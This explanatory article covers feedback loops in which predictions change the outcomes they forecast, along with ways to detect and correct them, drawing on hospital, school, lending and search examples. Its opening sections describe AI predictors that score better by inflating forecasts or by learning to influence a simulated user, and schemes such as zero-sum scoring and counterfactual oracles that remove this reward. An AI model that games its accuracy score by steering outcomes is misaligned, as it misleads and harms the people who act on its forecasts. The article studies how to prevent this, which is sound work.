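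| Predicted risk with extra care | What the hospital does | Patients who die | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (accurate) | Gives it | 20% | 0.16 |
| 95% (inflated) | Withholds it | 90% | 0.09 |

The last column shows the error for the option the hospital takes. The predicted risk without extra care is 90% in both rows, which is accurate. Inflating the predicted risk of the better treatment improves the predictor's score but leads to more deaths.

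Hudson proposes using two or more predictors and scoring each one relative to the others. With two, each one's score is the other's error minus its own, so the scores sum to zero. Under one decision rule in the paper, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast for each option. Suppose one predictor gives the inflated 95% and the other gives 20%. The hospital provides the extra care, 20% of patients die, and the errors are about 0.72 and 0.16, so the predictor that gave 95% scores −0.56. If both predictors say 95%, both score zero, but either could gain 0.56 by switching to 20%. Making the result more predictable no longer helps a predictor, because it lowers both errors equally.

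Hudson proves that under this scheme the decision-maker takes their preferred action in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no predictor could gain by changing only its own forecasts. No other kind of scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can achieve this. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. The options also have to be detailed enough, because if a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, a forecast that they won't enjoy the meal could still lead them to order something cheap.

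In Hudson's experiments, small models predicted results in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training deliberately included the effect of the predictions on a simulated user's choice of action. With ordinary scoring, the models became very accurate about whichever action the user took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the user's results kept rising. A second experiment started with models that had already learned to influence the user. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a model's predictions removed this behavior faster than training that only removed the incentive. Hudson calls the environment a toy and says the method needs testing on real data.

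### Scoring only the predictions that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a counterfactual oracle, which removes the reward for influence by scoring only the answers that nobody reads. After the oracle answers, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores it once the result is known. Otherwise, people see the answer and the oracle gets no reward. The oracle's best strategy is therefore to predict what would happen if nobody read its prediction.

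In one test of the idea, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict what companies would earn if nobody saw the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 in that case, it correctly predicted 6, and publishing that figure raised the profit to 7.8. Retraining on published forecasts would have led the network to predict 10.5, the figure that comes true when published.

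A counterfactual oracle's published answers can be wrong, and its users have to remember that it predicts what would happen if nobody read the answer. People often want warnings to turn out wrong, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks an oracle to identify future risks would like its predictions to lead people to prevent those risks.

The method needs a lot of data because it trains only on questions whose answers are hidden. If the draw hides one answer in a hundred, 100,000 training examples require ten million questions. Users have to manage without the hidden answers. They can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. They also have to let the hidden cases play out, since a hidden prediction about a medical treatment can't be used for training unless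 someone tries the treatment.

Wei Dai describes the scheme in machine-learning terms as supervised training on a random sample of live questions, using results that the system's answers can't affect. Holdout groups use the same principle. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* notes that people who label results by hand can often label only a small fraction anyway, which makes training on a sample less of a drawback. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* instead hides the answers only within the world model that the oracle uses for planning. Users could then read every answer, but the answers would be only as good as that model.

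### Language models trained to forecast events

Developers now train language models directly on whether real events happened. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 100,000 past questions, 90,000 of them synthetic, and gave the models news articles from before each prediction date. The best system, an ensemble of seven training runs, had a squared error (Brier score) of 0.190, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. It also made a 10% return in simulated trading on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Because the bets were simulated, they couldn't move the market's prices.

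In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to search for its own evidence, using more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. They filtered out search results published after each question's cutoff date to keep the model from finding the answers.

Training on past questions prevents the model's own forecasts from affecting its training data. Nobody read those forecasts before the events happened, so every question is like one where the counterfactual oracle's answer is hidden, except that users don't have to go without an answer. But other people's forecasts were public at the time. If a bank failed after analysts warned that it would, the record includes depositors' reactions to the warning, and the model learns how such events turn out when analysts issue warnings. Training on past questions also doesn't stop a model from reasoning about its readers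 once people use it.

Newer methods train models on questions about events that haven't happened yet. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe FutureWorld, which lets a model gather evidence on open questions and rewards it after they are resolved. Using open questions avoids the problem that past ones may already appear in a model's earlier training text. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that also trains on open questions, but another language model sets the reward by grading the forecaster's work against fixed criteria. Outcomes don't enter that reward, so people's reactions to a forecast can't affect the reward by changing the outcome.

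Training on questions about future events would bring back the feedback loop if people acted on the model's forecasts and developers then trained on what followed. If developers keep the forecasts private until the events are over, the outcomes are as independent of the model as those of past events. The risk of a loop also depends on the question, since a published forecast can't affect an earthquake but might change a share price or start a bank run.

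The training method would also matter. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward. If developers published each forecast and rewarded its accuracy, training would also strengthen forecasts that scored well because readers had made them come true. This would restore the influence term that is missing from supervised training. GRPO, the algorithm that Afifi and colleagues used, compares several answers to the same question. If all the answers face the same real event, a more predictable result raises all their scores together, so much of the reward for influence should cancel, as in Hudson's scheme. This is a deduction from how the scores work, and testing it would require publishing forecasts that people act on.

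## How to detect the loop

A dashboard that tracks a model's accuracy is not enough to detect a feedback loop, because it only compares predictions with results. If fewer patients are readmitted than a model predicted, care may have improved or the model may have become less accurate, as with the readmission model at Vanderbilt.

Accuracy metrics can also look perfect after a loop has caused harm. In the runaway school, forecasts of 80% and 50% match the results every year. The AUC can rise or fall whether people gain or lose, and refitting the model restores its calibration. Detecting a loop requires evidence that the predictions caused some of the outcomes, which accuracy figures alone can't provide.

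### Adding noise to the predictions

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, proposed adding a small amount of random noise to each prediction before publishing it, then checking whether the noise affects the model's later predictions. They define feedback as the difference between the model's next prediction and the one it would have made if no prediction had been published. Nobody can observe that hypothetical prediction. But the noise is unrelated to everything else, so if later predictions are higher where the noise was positive and lower where it was negative, the published predictions must have influenced them.

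The developers log the original prediction, the noise and the next prediction. If the response is proportional, they can estimate it as

feedback = Cov(next prediction, noise) / Var(noise)

which is the slope of a line fitted through the next predictions plotted against the noise.

In the tutoring example with g = 4, tutors help 60% of the pupils in a group whose forecast is 68%. If the school shows the tutors 73% instead, they help 80% of the group, and its pass rate is 74% instead of 68%. Raising the forecast by 5 percentage points has raised help by 20 points and the pass rate by 6. The refitted model's forecast rises by the same 6 points, so the slope is 6 / 5 = 1.2, which is the loop gain.

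A single group isn't enough, because pass rates also change for other reasons. Suppose a district has 100 such groups with forecasts near 68%, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to add or subtract 5 points. The standard error of the estimated gain is roughly

(natural variation in the next prediction) / (size of the noise × √number of predictions)

If pass rates naturally vary by about 5 points, the standard error is 5 / (5 × 10) = 0.1. An estimate of 1.2 would then be clear evidence of a loop, but would only just distinguish a runaway loop from one with a gain of 1. With noise of 1 point, the district would need 2,500 groups for the same precision. An online service with 100,000 cases could use noise a fifth as large as the natural variation and still get a standard error of about 0.016.

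Wager and colleagues developed the test for a search engine, where many models feed into one another and engineers can't list every way a prediction might feed back into the model that made it. In their example, a model scores how "newsy" search results are, based partly on how often people click on them. The search engine features the newsy results, which get more clicks and therefore higher scores.

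The pilot used a classifier that was already running in a search engine and was about to be connected more closely to other systems. The researchers added artificial feedback to old log data, using about six rules that raised some inputs after a positive prediction. They simulated five periods with roughly 50,000 cases. The test recovered the approximate shape of the added feedback, although the rules broke one of the test's assumptions. The average effect was well within the classifier's ordinary noise, so the method can detect a loop that engineers would probably not notice. But the fit relied on knowing in advance where the response might jump, and the pilot doesn't show whether the live search engine had a feedback loop.

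The noise test measures the response only near the predictions people currently see. In the runaway school, tutors already help everyone in A and nobody in B, so moving either forecast by 2 points changes nothing. The test would find a gain of zero, even though the whole 30-point gap comes from the forecasts. The test also can't detect an effect that raises every later prediction by the same amount. Developers also have to add noise at the level at which the model learns. If the school drew separate noise for each pupil, the noise would mostly cancel out within a group of 1,000, and the group's next forecast would barely move.

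Predictions can also change which cases the model receives. A video site that recommends cookery clips may attract more people who like cooking. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that standard tools for detecting changes in a data stream can't distinguish changes the model caused from other changes. Their method, CheckerBoard, temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. It predicts "yes" for cases in some ranges of an input and "no" for the rest, then swaps the two after a set period. If a kind of case becomes more common whenever it gets one of the predictions, the prediction is probably the cause.

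In simulations with 100,000 cases, longer periods between swaps made detection more reliable. The method raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without feedback, despite a nominal significance level of 1%. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested it only on artificial data and on real datasets to which they had added feedback. A video site might accept some arbitrary recommendations to run the test, but a hospital could hardly give patients risk scores that ignore their condition.

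### Using old predictions as inputs

Many organisations won't knowingly show people altered predictions. They can instead save each prediction with its inputs and its result, and later fit a second model that predicts the result from both. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when this works. The second model should estimate

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

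which is the average result for people with inputs x if someone sets their prediction to ŷ. A positive finding is that this average changes with ŷ while x stays the same. A school that knew it could work out how a new model's forecasts would affect exam results before showing them to any tutor.

Private information is less of a problem here than in studies of treatments, because a prediction depends only on the model's inputs, which its developers have.

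This is difficult because a prediction is usually a fixed function of those inputs. In the school's first year with g = 4, every A pupil has a forecast of 74% and every B pupil 62%, and the groups pass at 75.2% and 60.8%. Those results fit the true explanation, that a pass rate differs from 68% by 1.2 times as much as the forecast does. They fit equally well if A pupils are stronger and the forecasts have no effect. The two explanations imply different pass rates if the school showed 68% for both groups, but it has never done that, so no amount of data from that year can show which is correct.

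Saving predictions and using them carelessly can make forecasts less accurate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated reactions to predictions using American census records. When the predictions were a fixed linear function of the inputs, the second model, which used those predictions, attributed everything to them. It then forecast the results of a new model less accurately than a model that ignored predictions.

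The effect can provably be separated out under any of three conditions. One is randomness in the predictions, so that people with the same inputs sometimes get different predictions. The noise test provides this randomness, as does noise that an organisation adds to protect privacy. In simulations, even a little noise was enough.

An analyst can also identify the prediction's effect on the result if the deployed model is more complicated than the direct link between inputs and results. Suppose the result is y = 2x + 0.5ŷ and the deployed model predicts ŷ = x² + x. The data then follow y = 2.5x + 0.5x². If the analyst knows that the direct link is a straight line, the x² term must come from the prediction, so the prediction's effect is 0.5, which leaves 2 for the direct effect of x. If the model had predicted ŷ = x, the data would follow y = 2.5x, and the analyst couldn't tell how much of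 the 2.5 came from the prediction. This method requires knowing that the direct link is straight, which the same data can't confirm.

The remaining condition applies when predictions come in a few categories, such as "at risk" and "not at risk". Pupils just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike but get different labels, so a jump in results at the cut-off shows the label's effect, provided everything else varies smoothly there. Estimating the effect further from the cut-off requires assuming that the label has the same effect on everyone.

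In simulations that met any one of these conditions, the second model did about as well as a model trained on data from the new deployment. The proofs also assume that predictions don't change the inputs, so they don't cover the patrol software, whose inputs depend on where it sent officers. They further assume that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else's result, which is false if tutors have limited hours and extra help for one student leaves less for another.

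Changes to a model over the years can also provide the missing variation. The Zillow study used changes to the company's algorithm in this way. But if the school compares one year with the next, it has to be sure that nothing else affecting the results changed at the same time.

### Testing for private information

These methods measure how people respond to predictions. Finding out whether the people in the loop have information that the model lacks requires a different test. Comparing their accuracy with the model's isn't enough, because someone can have valuable information and still use it badly.

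Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use pairs of cases with the same recorded inputs. The test needs those inputs, a human forecast for each case and the result:

1. Match cases into pairs that are identical, or nearly so, in their recorded inputs.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two human forecasts.
3. Calculate the total error of the forecasts after the swaps.
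4. Repeat many times, and count how often the error is as low as it was with the real forecasts.

If people know nothing beyond the recorded inputs, swapping their forecasts between cases that look the same in the data shouldn't matter. If swapping nearly always makes the forecasts worse, people were distinguishing between those cases.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals. They treated the doctor's decision to admit a patient as a forecast that the patient would need urgent treatment, die within 30 days, or be readmitted within 30 days of being sent home. The recorded inputs were the nine facts in the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk for these patients.

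The doctors had information that no model could get from the score's nine inputs, even though their decisions were less accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% of patients had one of the bad outcomes, and they were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients with bad outcomes, against the doctors' 99%. But among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have increased the error in 42 pairs and reduced it in only 2. An imbalance that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The doctors might have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

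Alur and colleagues warn that they don't consider forecasts that lead to actions affecting the outcome, which is a serious limitation in a feedback loop. The original tutors chose pupils without regard to ability, but their help made those pupils more likely to pass. An analyst who treated those choices as forecasts of success would wrongly conclude from the test that the tutors could spot good pupils. The test can also miss real knowledge. When tutors helped the B pupils they could tell were struggling, those pupils passed almost as often as the rest, which left little evidence of what the tutors knew. The test is most reliable when people write down a forecast before anyone acts, or when the action can't change the result.

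Diagnosis meets the requirement that the forecast not affect the result, because naming a disease doesn't change whether the patient already has it. But two chest X-rays are never identical, so cases can't be matched exactly. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) therefore groups cases that a whole class of models can't tell apart. Within such a group, the covariance between the predictions of any model in the class and the true results is at most a small number α. For models that give yes-or-no predictions, the paper proves that if one of them could account for what the expert knows, the covariance between the expert's forecasts and the results would be at most √(α/2). A larger covariance is evidence that the expert is adding information those models don't capture.

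They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading models from a public competition and three radiologists. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the models at detecting partial or complete collapse of a lung. But all eight models predicted a collapse for 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total. Among those who didn't have one, the three radiologists correctly said so for 43%, 48% and 19%. The radiologists also missed some real collapses in this group. The most cautious radiologist caught 93% of them, and the others caught 84% and 73%.

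The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no private information in the usual sense, but they read the images differently from the models. A positive result therefore doesn't show whether people have extra facts or extra skill. Developers can record a missing fact, but they may need a better model to match a skill. The study used the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the correct answer, so a habit that radiologists share could look like insight.

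### Trials that hide the predictions

The most direct way to learn whether predictions change results is to show them in some randomly chosen places and hide them in others. A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole wards, schools or police districts rather than individual people, because predictions about one person often affect how staff treat others. A doctor who learns from one patient's alert may apply the lesson to the next patient, and a tutor who spends an extra hour with one pupil has an hour less for someone else.

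The trial needs a record of who saw predictions and a result that staff measure the same way everywhere. It also needs a record of the hidden predictions, so that researchers can compare people with the same forecast in both arms. If results differ by more than chance would explain, then showing the predictions affected the results. Researchers can conclude this without knowing what staff did in response.

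The main drawback of assigning whole groups is that the trial must be larger, because people in the same place tend to have similar results. Suppose a trial has 40 schools with 200 pupils each, and 5% of the variation in results is between schools. Assigning whole schools multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 1 + 199 × 0.05, or about 11, so the 8,000 pupils provide as much information as about 730 pupils assigned individually. With pass rates near 68%, a difference of less than about 7 points between the two arms could easily be chance.

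A trial can also miss a loop if it compares only overall pass rates. With g = 4, the overall pass rate after one year is 68% with or without forecasts, because B loses whatever help A gains. Only the gap between the groups differs, at 14.4 points with forecasts and 12 without. With g = 2, the gap with forecasts is 7.2 points, so a trial would correctly show that forecasts narrowed it, although the loop gain is positive. If g were 3⅓, tutors using the forecasts would help the same shares of A and B as they used to by habit. The trial would show no effect, even though the loop gain is 1 and the gap would now persist if the school moved the tutors' office. A trial measures the effect of replacing old habits with forecasts, but detecting the loop requires measuring the effect of changing the forecasts, as the noise test does.

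### Monitoring when treatment follows the alert

Patients and staff keep changing after a trial ends, so a model can get worse later. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, study how a hospital can detect this when doctors give extra treatment to the patients the model flags. They monitor only the patients who didn't get the extra treatment, since it can't have changed those patients' outcomes.

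These patients mostly had low predicted risks, so their overall error rate or AUC would be misleading. The researchers instead check calibration at each level of risk, for example whether 30% of the untreated patients with a 30% forecast have the bad outcome. This works if, among patients with the same forecast, doctors' choices are unrelated to how the patients would fare untreated. It can also work if doctors use private information, provided the distortion this causes stays constant. Suppose doctors treat the sickest-looking patients, so only 20% of the untreated patients with a 30% forecast have the outcome. If that figure later rises to 28%, the hospital can still conclude that risk has risen by 8 percentage points.

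A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart helps distinguish a real change from luck. It adds up the differences between results and expectations, starting from whichever past date makes the total largest. Random differences tend to cancel out, but a persistent difference raises the total until it crosses a limit and triggers an alarm. The hospital sets the limit according to how many false alarms it will tolerate.

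Doctors' trust in the model can make its deterioration harder to detect on the chart. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than when doctors ignored the predictions, because few of those patients were left untreated for the chart to monitor. When it also deteriorated for low-risk patients, trust made little difference. In another simulation, doctors began relying more on private information just as the model deteriorated, which reduced the chance of detection by 30%.

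The researchers also ran the chart on past records of nausea and vomiting after surgery, from 2,434 patients in San Francisco. Monitoring started in December 2019, and the chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun in May. The researchers list several possible causes, including new rules for anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of patients during the pandemic and the effects of the virus itself. The hospital wasn't using the model, so its predictions can't have been the cause. The example shows that the chart can detect a change in real records, but finding the cause takes further investigation.

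*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared six monitoring procedures in simulations of a hospital model that predicts readmissions so that staff can book follow-up appointments for high-risk patients. Half of the procedures used data in which appointments were partly randomised. Randomising sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment, which doctors gave less often, but slowed it when the change affected patients without one. The most sensitive procedures looked for groups of patients whose predictions were too extreme. A simple monitor that ignored treatment was the fastest when risk rose for everybody, partly because treatment had already made the model look worse, but it was among the slowest in some other cases.

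Without randomised treatment, all of these procedures depend on assumptions about why doctors treat some patients and not others. Fybish and Susnjak similarly argue that causal monitoring in general works only if the data are enough to identify the model's effect. This kind of monitoring is also designed to find other problems despite the loop. To detect the loop itself, a hospital would have to compare treated patients with untreated ones, or track how treatment rates change with the predictions.

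### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Data needed | Main cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise test | Original predictions, noise, later predictions | Some people get slightly wrong predictions | Responses by any route, near current predictions |
| CheckerBoard | A long stream of cases with forced predictions | Predictions ignore the case during the test | Changes in which cases turn up |
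| Predictions as inputs | Inputs, predictions and results | Little, but strong assumptions unless predictions vary at random | The effect of a prediction on that person's result |
| Swapping human forecasts | Inputs, human forecasts and results | Little, if forecasts are on record | Private information or extra skill |
| Cluster-randomised trial | Results from many sites, with predictions hidden at some | Many sites, and a delay in using the model at some of them | The total effect of showing predictions |
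| Monitoring untreated patients | Predictions, treatments and results | Staff time to investigate alarms | Deterioration that treatment would otherwise hide |

Most of these methods need saved predictions, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say public datasets rarely include. If a school also recorded what staff did, it could estimate the loop gain in two parts, by measuring how much forecasts change help and how much help changes results. But a record of help is not enough to measure how much forecasts change it. Before the school had any forecasts, tutors helped 80% of A and 40% of B. Someone who compared those shares with forecasts of 74% and 62% would conclude that g was 3.3, even though the difference in help was due to the location of the tutors' office.

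## How to correct the loop

The invented school could most easily correct the loop by logging which pupils the tutors help. It could then estimate two pass rates for each group, one with help and one without, and the head teacher would see that help affects the results and group doesn't. This works only if the tutors chose pupils for reasons that the school also recorded. Otherwise, the school has to accept a range of estimates, collect new data, or predict something other than exam results.

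### Recording what people did

Statisticians have two standard ways to turn a record of actions into a prediction under intervention. Standardisation, also called g-computation, starts with a model of the result that includes the action as an input. The analyst then predicts everyone's result with the action set to the same value, and averages. *G-computation for increasing performances of clinical trials with individual randomization* (2024) describes these two steps for randomised trials. If R stands for the recorded reasons behind people's choices, the formula is

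E[Y(a) | X = x] = Σᵣ P(R = r | X = x) × E[Y | X = x, R = r, A = a]

The tutors ignored ability, so the school does not need R, and the formula reduces to the pass rate among unhelped pupils in each group. That rate is 100 out of 200 in A and 300 out of 600 in B, or 50% for both.

Inverse probability weighting uses a model of the choice of action instead. If people with the same records had a chance p of receiving action a, each one who did receive it counts as 1/p people:

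E[Y(a) | X = x] = (1/n) × Σ Y / P(A = a | X = x, R)

The sum covers the people with inputs x who received action a, and n is the number of people with inputs x, whichever action they received.

| Pupils who went without help | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 200 | 600 |
| Passes among them | 100 | 300 |
| Chance of going without help | 20% | 60% |
| Weight of each pupil | 5 | 1.67 |
| Weighted passes out of 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

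The same calculation for helped pupils gives 800 passes out of 1,000 in both groups. The filter that discards discovered crimes in proportion to patrols works on the same principle.

In the invented hospital, doctors mostly treated severe patients, so treatment seemed to lower survival from 80% to 67%. Once the hospital records severity, the reason for the doctors' choices, standardisation gives the true survival rates of 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95% = 77.5% with treatment and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65% without it. Weighting gives the same answers.

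*Studying Competing Events with Federated Cumulative Incidence Curves* (2026) lists three assumptions behind such weights. Exchangeability means no private information remains, so people with the same records would have had the same results on average under the same action. Positivity means every kind of case has some chance of receiving each action. Consistency means the recorded action is the action in question, so "helped" shouldn't cover both an hour of tutoring and a whole term of it.

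The two methods give different answers when the data are sparse or one of the models is wrong. If tutors had helped 99% of group A, weighting would count each of the ten unhelped pupils as 100, and one extra pass would move the estimate by 10 percentage points. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (2025) notes that g-computation is more precise in such cases if its model of the results is correct.

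The historical policy π no longer affects either answer. Even if tutors reallocate their help in response to the predictions, the refitted model will still give 80% and 50%. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) describes a related use, moving a model to a population that differs only in how people are treated.

But the school has to start its log before everyone in A has a tutor and nobody in B does. After that, the records contain no A pupils without a tutor and no B pupils with one, so positivity fails. The pneumonia database had a similar gap, so no adjustment of hospital records could have estimated an asthmatic's risk of dying at home.

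### A test on four million patients

British doctors use a score called QRISK to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, which helps them decide whether to prescribe statins. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied several models to the records of 4 million people to predict such risks under different treatments. They report that ordinary prediction models are commonly wrong about the direction of blood-pressure drugs' effect. This is probably because doctors prescribe these drugs to patients at higher risk.

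One solution is to take the drug's effect from randomised trials and hold it fixed while fitting the rest of the model. Suppose the invented hospital never recorded severity, but a trial had found the drug's true average benefit of 12.5 points. Subtracting this from the treated patients' 67% survival leaves 54.5%, and averaging that with the untreated patients' 80% gives about 67% survival without treatment. The true figure is 65%, and the error remains because doctors treated the patients who gained most. Sperrin and colleagues also require that the trial's result apply to the new population and that there be no unmeasured confounding.

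This approach double-counts the benefit of treatment at the second appointment. A patient with a systolic blood pressure of 140 starts taking a drug and comes back with 130. The model subtracts the drug's full benefit from the patient's risk, and lowers the risk again because of the better reading. Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by continuing to enter 140, the last reading before treatment.

Fixing effects in advance makes a model less accurate, because fitting can no longer set them to the values that predict best. The researchers' final version therefore uses an ordinary prediction model at the first visit and adds causal effects only for later changes. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.001 for this version and 0.005 for one that fixed the effects throughout.

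The final version uses readings from whichever visit came first. It also assumes that two treatments with the same effect on blood pressure reduce heart disease equally through that effect. Routine records rarely include changes in diet or exercise, so the model can represent these only through measurements such as weight. The test used past records, so it provides no evidence on whether patients would do better if their doctors used the model.

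Balcarcel and colleagues think prediction under intervention is promising for intensive care but warn that it needs detailed data, ideally from randomised trials, and may require too much computation for real-time use.

Recording actions doesn't capture how people react to the predictions. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, argue that showing someone the predicted outcomes with and without help usually affects only which option they choose, not how either would turn out. They assume that the person who chooses doesn't also provide the help, and that the people concerned either aren't told the predictions or are told them tactfully. The tutors don't meet the first condition because they both choose the pupils and teach them, so a tutor who reads that a pupil will probably pass with help might prepare less.

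### Bounds on what nobody recorded

If the tutors acted on private information, unhelped pupils are a poor guide to how the helped ones would have done alone. The school can still work out a range for the pass rate without help. In group B, 60% of pupils went without help and half of them passed. The group's pass rate without help would be between 0.6 × 50% = 30%, if all of the other 40% would have failed, and 70%, if all of them would have passed.

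An assumption about the helped pupils narrows this range. Let δ be their unaided pass rate minus that of the unhelped pupils. Then, for group B,

pass rate without help = 50% + 0.4 × δ

If δ is at most 10 points in either direction, the answer lies between 46% and 54%. For group A, where tutors helped 80% of pupils, the same assumption gives a range of 42% to 58%. Without it, the range for A is 10% to 90%. The ranges for A and B overlap, so the head teacher has no reason to think B pupils are weaker.

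The ranges also widen as a runaway loop leaves fewer students without help. Once tutors help everyone in A, the unaided pass rate there could be anything from 0% to 100%.

But if the assumed limit on δ is too narrow, the range misses the true pass rate. When the B tutors picked out struggling pupils, about 63% of the unhelped pupils passed, and δ was −33 points. A school that assumed δ was within 10 points of zero would put the unaided pass rate between 59% and 67%, although it was really 50%. The range without any assumption, 38% to 78%, includes the true rate.

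*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops this approach for models with selective labels. One option is to assume limits on how many times as likely the outcome is among unobserved cases as among similar observed ones. In the bail example, 15% of the released defendants missed court. If the jailed defendants were between one and two times as likely to miss court, the risk for everyone with that file would be between 15% and 21%. The true risk was 25%, above this range, because the jailed defendants were about 2.7 times as likely to miss court.

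Other data can replace some of the guesswork. Suppose a more lenient judge, who receives similar defendants at random, releases 900 out of 1,000, and 210 of them miss court. Whatever the 100 in jail would have done, the overall risk must be between 21% and 31%. The same calculation gives a range of 9% to 49% under the stricter judge, who released only 600. A lender could instead use an outcome it sees for everyone, such as default on a credit card, if that outcome is as informative about rejected applicants as about accepted ones.

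Rambachan and colleagues tried their method on 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. Some applicants turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because they had another one the bank didn't know about. The researchers compared an ordinary risk score with one that allowed applicants without a loan to be up to twice as likely to default as similar borrowers. If the bank had lent only to the safest third, the two scores would have led to different decisions on 10.1% of applications.

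In a separate evaluation, an ordinary score had an AUC of 0.637, assuming that applicants with and without a loan were alike. If applicants without a loan were up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705. A more robust finding was that the score's squared error was 24% higher for applicants with below-median incomes. This difference could disappear only if applicants without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default. We can't tell from the data which score was right, because loans that nobody took out have no outcome.

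Bounds take little computation and allow for private information as well as recorded actions. However, they give a less precise answer, and someone has to defend the limit on δ, which can't be confirmed from the records. They also describe past behaviour, so they don't cover how people will react to a new prediction.

### Keeping some cases away from the model

A holdout group is a set of cases for which the model's predictions are withheld, so that developers can retrain the model on outcomes it didn't influence. The counterfactual oracle's hidden answers serve the same purpose. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) worked out how large the group should be. They stress that a hospital has to create it deliberately. Patients who had a score but went untreated are not a substitute, since doctors may have decided they looked well enough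 not to need treatment.

A small group leads to an inaccurate model for everyone else, while a large one leaves many people without the model's benefits. For a population of N people with n held out, the total cost is

cost(n) = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost for a person without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on n cases.

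In this invented example, a hospital has 100,000 patients. Without a score, 3% suffer a complication. With a score, the rate is 2% plus 10/n, where n is the size of the training sample, so the rate falls as the sample grows.

| Patients held out | Complications among them | Complications among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 2,970 | 3,000 |
| 2,500 | 75 | 2,340 | 2,415 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 1,890 | 2,190 |
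| 40,000 | 1,200 | 1,215 | 2,415 |

The best size for the holdout group is 10,000 patients. Holding out only 2,500 would add 225 complications, while holding out 17,500 would add about 32, so it's safer to err on the large side. If the hospital had four times as many patients, the best group would be only about twice as large.

The paper's main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. The ASPRE score helps doctors decide which women should take aspirin to prevent it. For a population with about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated that the best holdout size was 10,271 women, or 2.6%. A more flexible method gave a size of 13,313, with almost the same number of expected cases (8,164 instead of 8,172). By their figures, the smaller group would have roughly 15 to 35 more cases than if doctors had used the score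 for those women as well. These numbers are illustrative, because the researchers didn't have the original data and used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size.

If a hospital uses holdout groups, the total extra harm from imperfect predictions can provably grow more slowly than the population. If it never updates the model, or retrains it on everyone, this harm grows at least in proportion to the population. The proof assumes that risks keep changing and that more accurate scores lead to better results for patients. The second assumption fails for the radiotherapy model, which was accurate but harmful.

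A holdout group also can't correct the original misattribution. If the school hid its forecasts from the tutors for some pupils, the tutors would return to their old habits, and the refitted model would again predict 74% for A and 62% for B. Held-out asthmatics would still go straight to intensive care and still look safe. A holdout group removes the effects of people acting on predictions or reacting to their own scores, even if nobody records either, but the data still reflect the habits and private information that shaped them before the model existed.

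Holding out cases works only if staff treat them as they would have without the model. Doctors who have learned from the scores which patients are at risk may apply that knowledge to the held-out patients too. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that separate doctors could treat the held-out patients, if that is ethically acceptable.

### Randomising the help

To remove the effect of habits and private information, the school has to randomise the help itself. Suppose it draws lots among 400 pupils in each group, so that 200 get a tutor and 200 don't. The pass rates of the two halves directly estimate the true rates of 80% and 50%, each with a standard error of about 3 points. Tutors' knowledge of who is struggling can't distort the comparison, because it doesn't affect who gets a tutor.

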